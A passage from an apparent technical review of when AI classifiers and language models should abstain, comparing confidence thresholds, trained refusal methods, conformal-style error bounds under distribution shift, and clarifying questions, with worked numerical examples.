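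A designer can therefore choose a threshold from labelled examples instead of taking the probability literally. Plaut and colleagues did this with only 20 questions, and the models' scores improved substantially under rules that deducted one or two points for a wrong answer. Twenty examples would be too few for the 1,000 altered messages. With an error rate of 2%, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing no errors, and a threshold cannot be fitted to such a sample.

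Even a carefully chosen threshold can do harm. Doku's theorem gives the exact condition under which raising a threshold never lowers accuracy. Let SA(t) be the accuracy of all answers with confidence of at least t. Raising the threshold from t₁ to t₂ removes the answers in the band between them, and

SA(t₁) = w × SA(t₂) + (1 − w) × (accuracy in the band),

where w is the share of the original answers that remain. Because SA(t₁) is a weighted average, SA(t₂) can't be lower than SA(t₁) unless the removed band was more accurate than the answers that remain. If no band is more accurate than the answers above it, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy. The poisoned web pages violated this condition, since a higher threshold there left a larger share of errors among the accepted decisions.

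The condition rules out harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit. For example, a score that is 99% for every message meets the condition because there are no lower bands to compare, but no threshold on that score can separate right answers from wrong ones.

Doku tested the idea on predictions of film ratings, using the number of past ratings to measure confidence. When the users were new, leaving out the least certain 25% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the test used later ratings, made as conditions changed, leaving out 10% lowered the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but leaving out 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than making every prediction. A count of past ratings shows how much data the system has, but not whether the data are out of date. Disagreement among five models was a better guide, cutting the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

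Doku recommends checking for inverted bands on held-out data before deployment. The same check can show where a score meets Chow's threshold. In a test that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways, accuracy rose steadily from band to band, but it exceeded 90% only in the top band, which contained the 233 stays with confidence above 0.82. If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, a system using these bands should pass the other 9,767 stays to a person.

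### Refusal learned in training

A developer can train the model to say "I don't know" instead of filtering its answers afterwards. Two papers from October 2026 compare these approaches on factual questions.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used the model Qwen3-14B and a scoring rule with a threshold τ. A right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and a refusal scores zero. The expected score for answering is

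p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ,

so answering pays when p exceeds τ. This is Chow's rule again, and the prices of 10 and 1 correspond to a τ of 0.9.

Training the model to decide for itself when to answer produced no consistent gains across 12 runs. A separately trained selector, which estimates from the question and the proposed answer whether the answer is right, did better on trivia questions than a threshold on the original model's calibrated confidence in its own answers. The selector accepted answers to 30.9% of the questions, with an error rate of 14.5%, while the threshold accepted answers to 20.2%, with an error rate of 23.0%. Per 1,000 questions, both accepted about 45 wrong answers, but the selector accepted roughly 264 right answers and the threshold 156.

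The selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the refusal runs were trained on 504, so the comparison is uneven and the trained-refusal result is inconclusive. When Terven and colleagues tested the selector on a second set of questions without refitting it, it still beat the threshold, but its average score was below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare methods at the same coverage, c, and split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

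r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the error rate before any abstention, G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For example, suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it corrects a net three answers and declines 30 questions, 24 of which it would have answered incorrectly. That leaves 13 errors in 70 answers, or 18.6%. The formula gives the same result, after rounding: 0.571 − 0.043 − 0.343 = 0.186.

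TruthRL trains a model with rewards of +1 for right answers, 0 for refusals and −1 for wrong answers. On average, 84.3% of the questions the trained model declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. A threshold on semantic entropy reached 84.6% without any training, while a threshold on the model's plain probabilities reached only 59.5%. TruthRL was therefore no better than semantic entropy at choosing what to decline, and its remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

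Zhang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy and then applied a threshold to a score read from the hidden features. At the same coverage, this method's error rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's. It won 17 of 27 comparisons, but at least that many wins would happen by chance about one time in eight if the comparisons were independent coin tosses. It led two other refusal-training methods by 8.1 and 9.4 points.

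The threshold is also easier to adjust than trained refusal. TruthRL's rewards make answering worthwhile when the chance of being right exceeds 50%, far below the 90% that the penalties of 10 and 1 require. Retraining with different rewards for refusing hardly changed how often the model answered, whereas a designer can move a threshold at any time. Neither paper tested trained refusal on messages with typos or missing words, like the running example.

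### Extra runs and feature detectors

The semantic-entropy result is good evidence for consistency checks on sampled answers, although on clean images consistency checks detected errors less well than confidence from a single run. The computing they need grows with the number of runs. Kamath and colleagues ran their model 30 times per question with random parts of the network switched off. Adding information from these runs to the calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 60.0%. A designer would have to decide whether about four more answers per 100 questions justify 30 times the computing.

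Feature-based detectors usually need only one run, but their alarms are a poor reason to decline. Kamath and colleagues report that a detector of unfamiliar questions did not work well for choosing which ones to answer. Such a detector suits the label-only policy better, because after an alarm the system still labels the customer's message and only leaves out the explanation. A hospital that follows the cautious view could respond to the same alarm by sending the whole case to a specialist.

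### Why a conformal guarantee lapses under shift

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set a threshold that limits the error rate among accepted answers. The method is closely related to conformal prediction, but it returns one answer or none instead of a set of options.

The designer collects labelled examples and fixes K candidate thresholds in advance. For each threshold, the method counts the n accepted answers, finds their observed error rate R̂, and computes an upper bound:

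B = R̂ + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n).

It then picks the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping B at or below the permitted error rate α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate among accepted answers is also at or below α.

Suppose α is 10%, δ is 5% and there are 20 candidate thresholds. If the system accepts 400 examples and 2% are wrong, B is 10.7% and the threshold fails. With 500 accepted examples at the same error rate, B is 9.7% and the threshold passes. The paper also gives an exact binomial bound, which would be below 5% in both cases and so needs fewer examples.

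The proof requires dividing δ among the K thresholds, because testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one will give a good result by chance. The paper's pseudocode leaves out this division and takes its thresholds from the calibration scores, so the proof doesn't cover the procedure as printed.

Like the no-flip certificate, this guarantee assumes that new messages come from the same source as the calibration examples. A new source can have a different error rate, which the bound doesn't cover. Suppose the designer calibrates on clean messages, and 2% of the accepted labels are wrong. Later, half of the accepted messages are altered, and 30% of the altered ones have wrong labels. The error rate among accepted labels is then 16%, which exceeds the stated limit of 10% even though the threshold hasn't changed.

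A score that responded to the alterations would at least make the system decline more often, which someone might notice. Without that response, the system accepts as many messages as before, and only newly labelled examples can reveal the problem.

Recalibrating can restore the guarantee, as it can for the certificate, but here it requires labels for the recent messages. There are also conformal methods for data that drift over time. But Doku argues that resetting a threshold doesn't help if the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty.

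The guarantee also depends on what the designer counts as an error. Among the 1,000 altered messages, 2% of the labels are wrong, but 16.7% of the replies have either a wrong label or a faulty explanation. If both count as errors and the score doesn't separate good replies from bad ones, no threshold will bring the error rate down to 10%. The method should then report that the target is unattainable, so the designer at least finds out before deployment.

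### Saying less, or asking

There is much less evidence on partial answers. Doku cites research on *hierarchical abstention*, in which a system gives a less specific answer so that it can respond to more inputs. Sending a label without an explanation follows the same idea.

A clarifying question could recover the missing fact. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.4 units and always leads to a correct explanation. Asking about all 1,000 altered messages would add 400 units to the 200 for wrong labels. The total of 600 is slightly less than the 641 for answering everything, but more than the 400 for sending only labels. If the support agent needs the explanation to act, so that omitting it carries a penalty of 1 unit instead of 0.2, the label-only total rises to 1,200 and asking has the lowest total of the three policies.

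The assistant can't ask a useful question without identifying what to ask about, and nothing in the altered message marks the sentence about yesterday's orders as doubtful. A detector that responds to the typos could trigger a general request to confirm the details, but it might not if the customer had typed everything else correctly.

The assistant could follow a fixed rule of attributing each claim to its source, which doesn't require a warning. For example, it could write, "The customer writes that yesterday's orders were affected." That sentence accurately reports the message, and the agent can tell from it that nobody has yet checked the claim against the order records.
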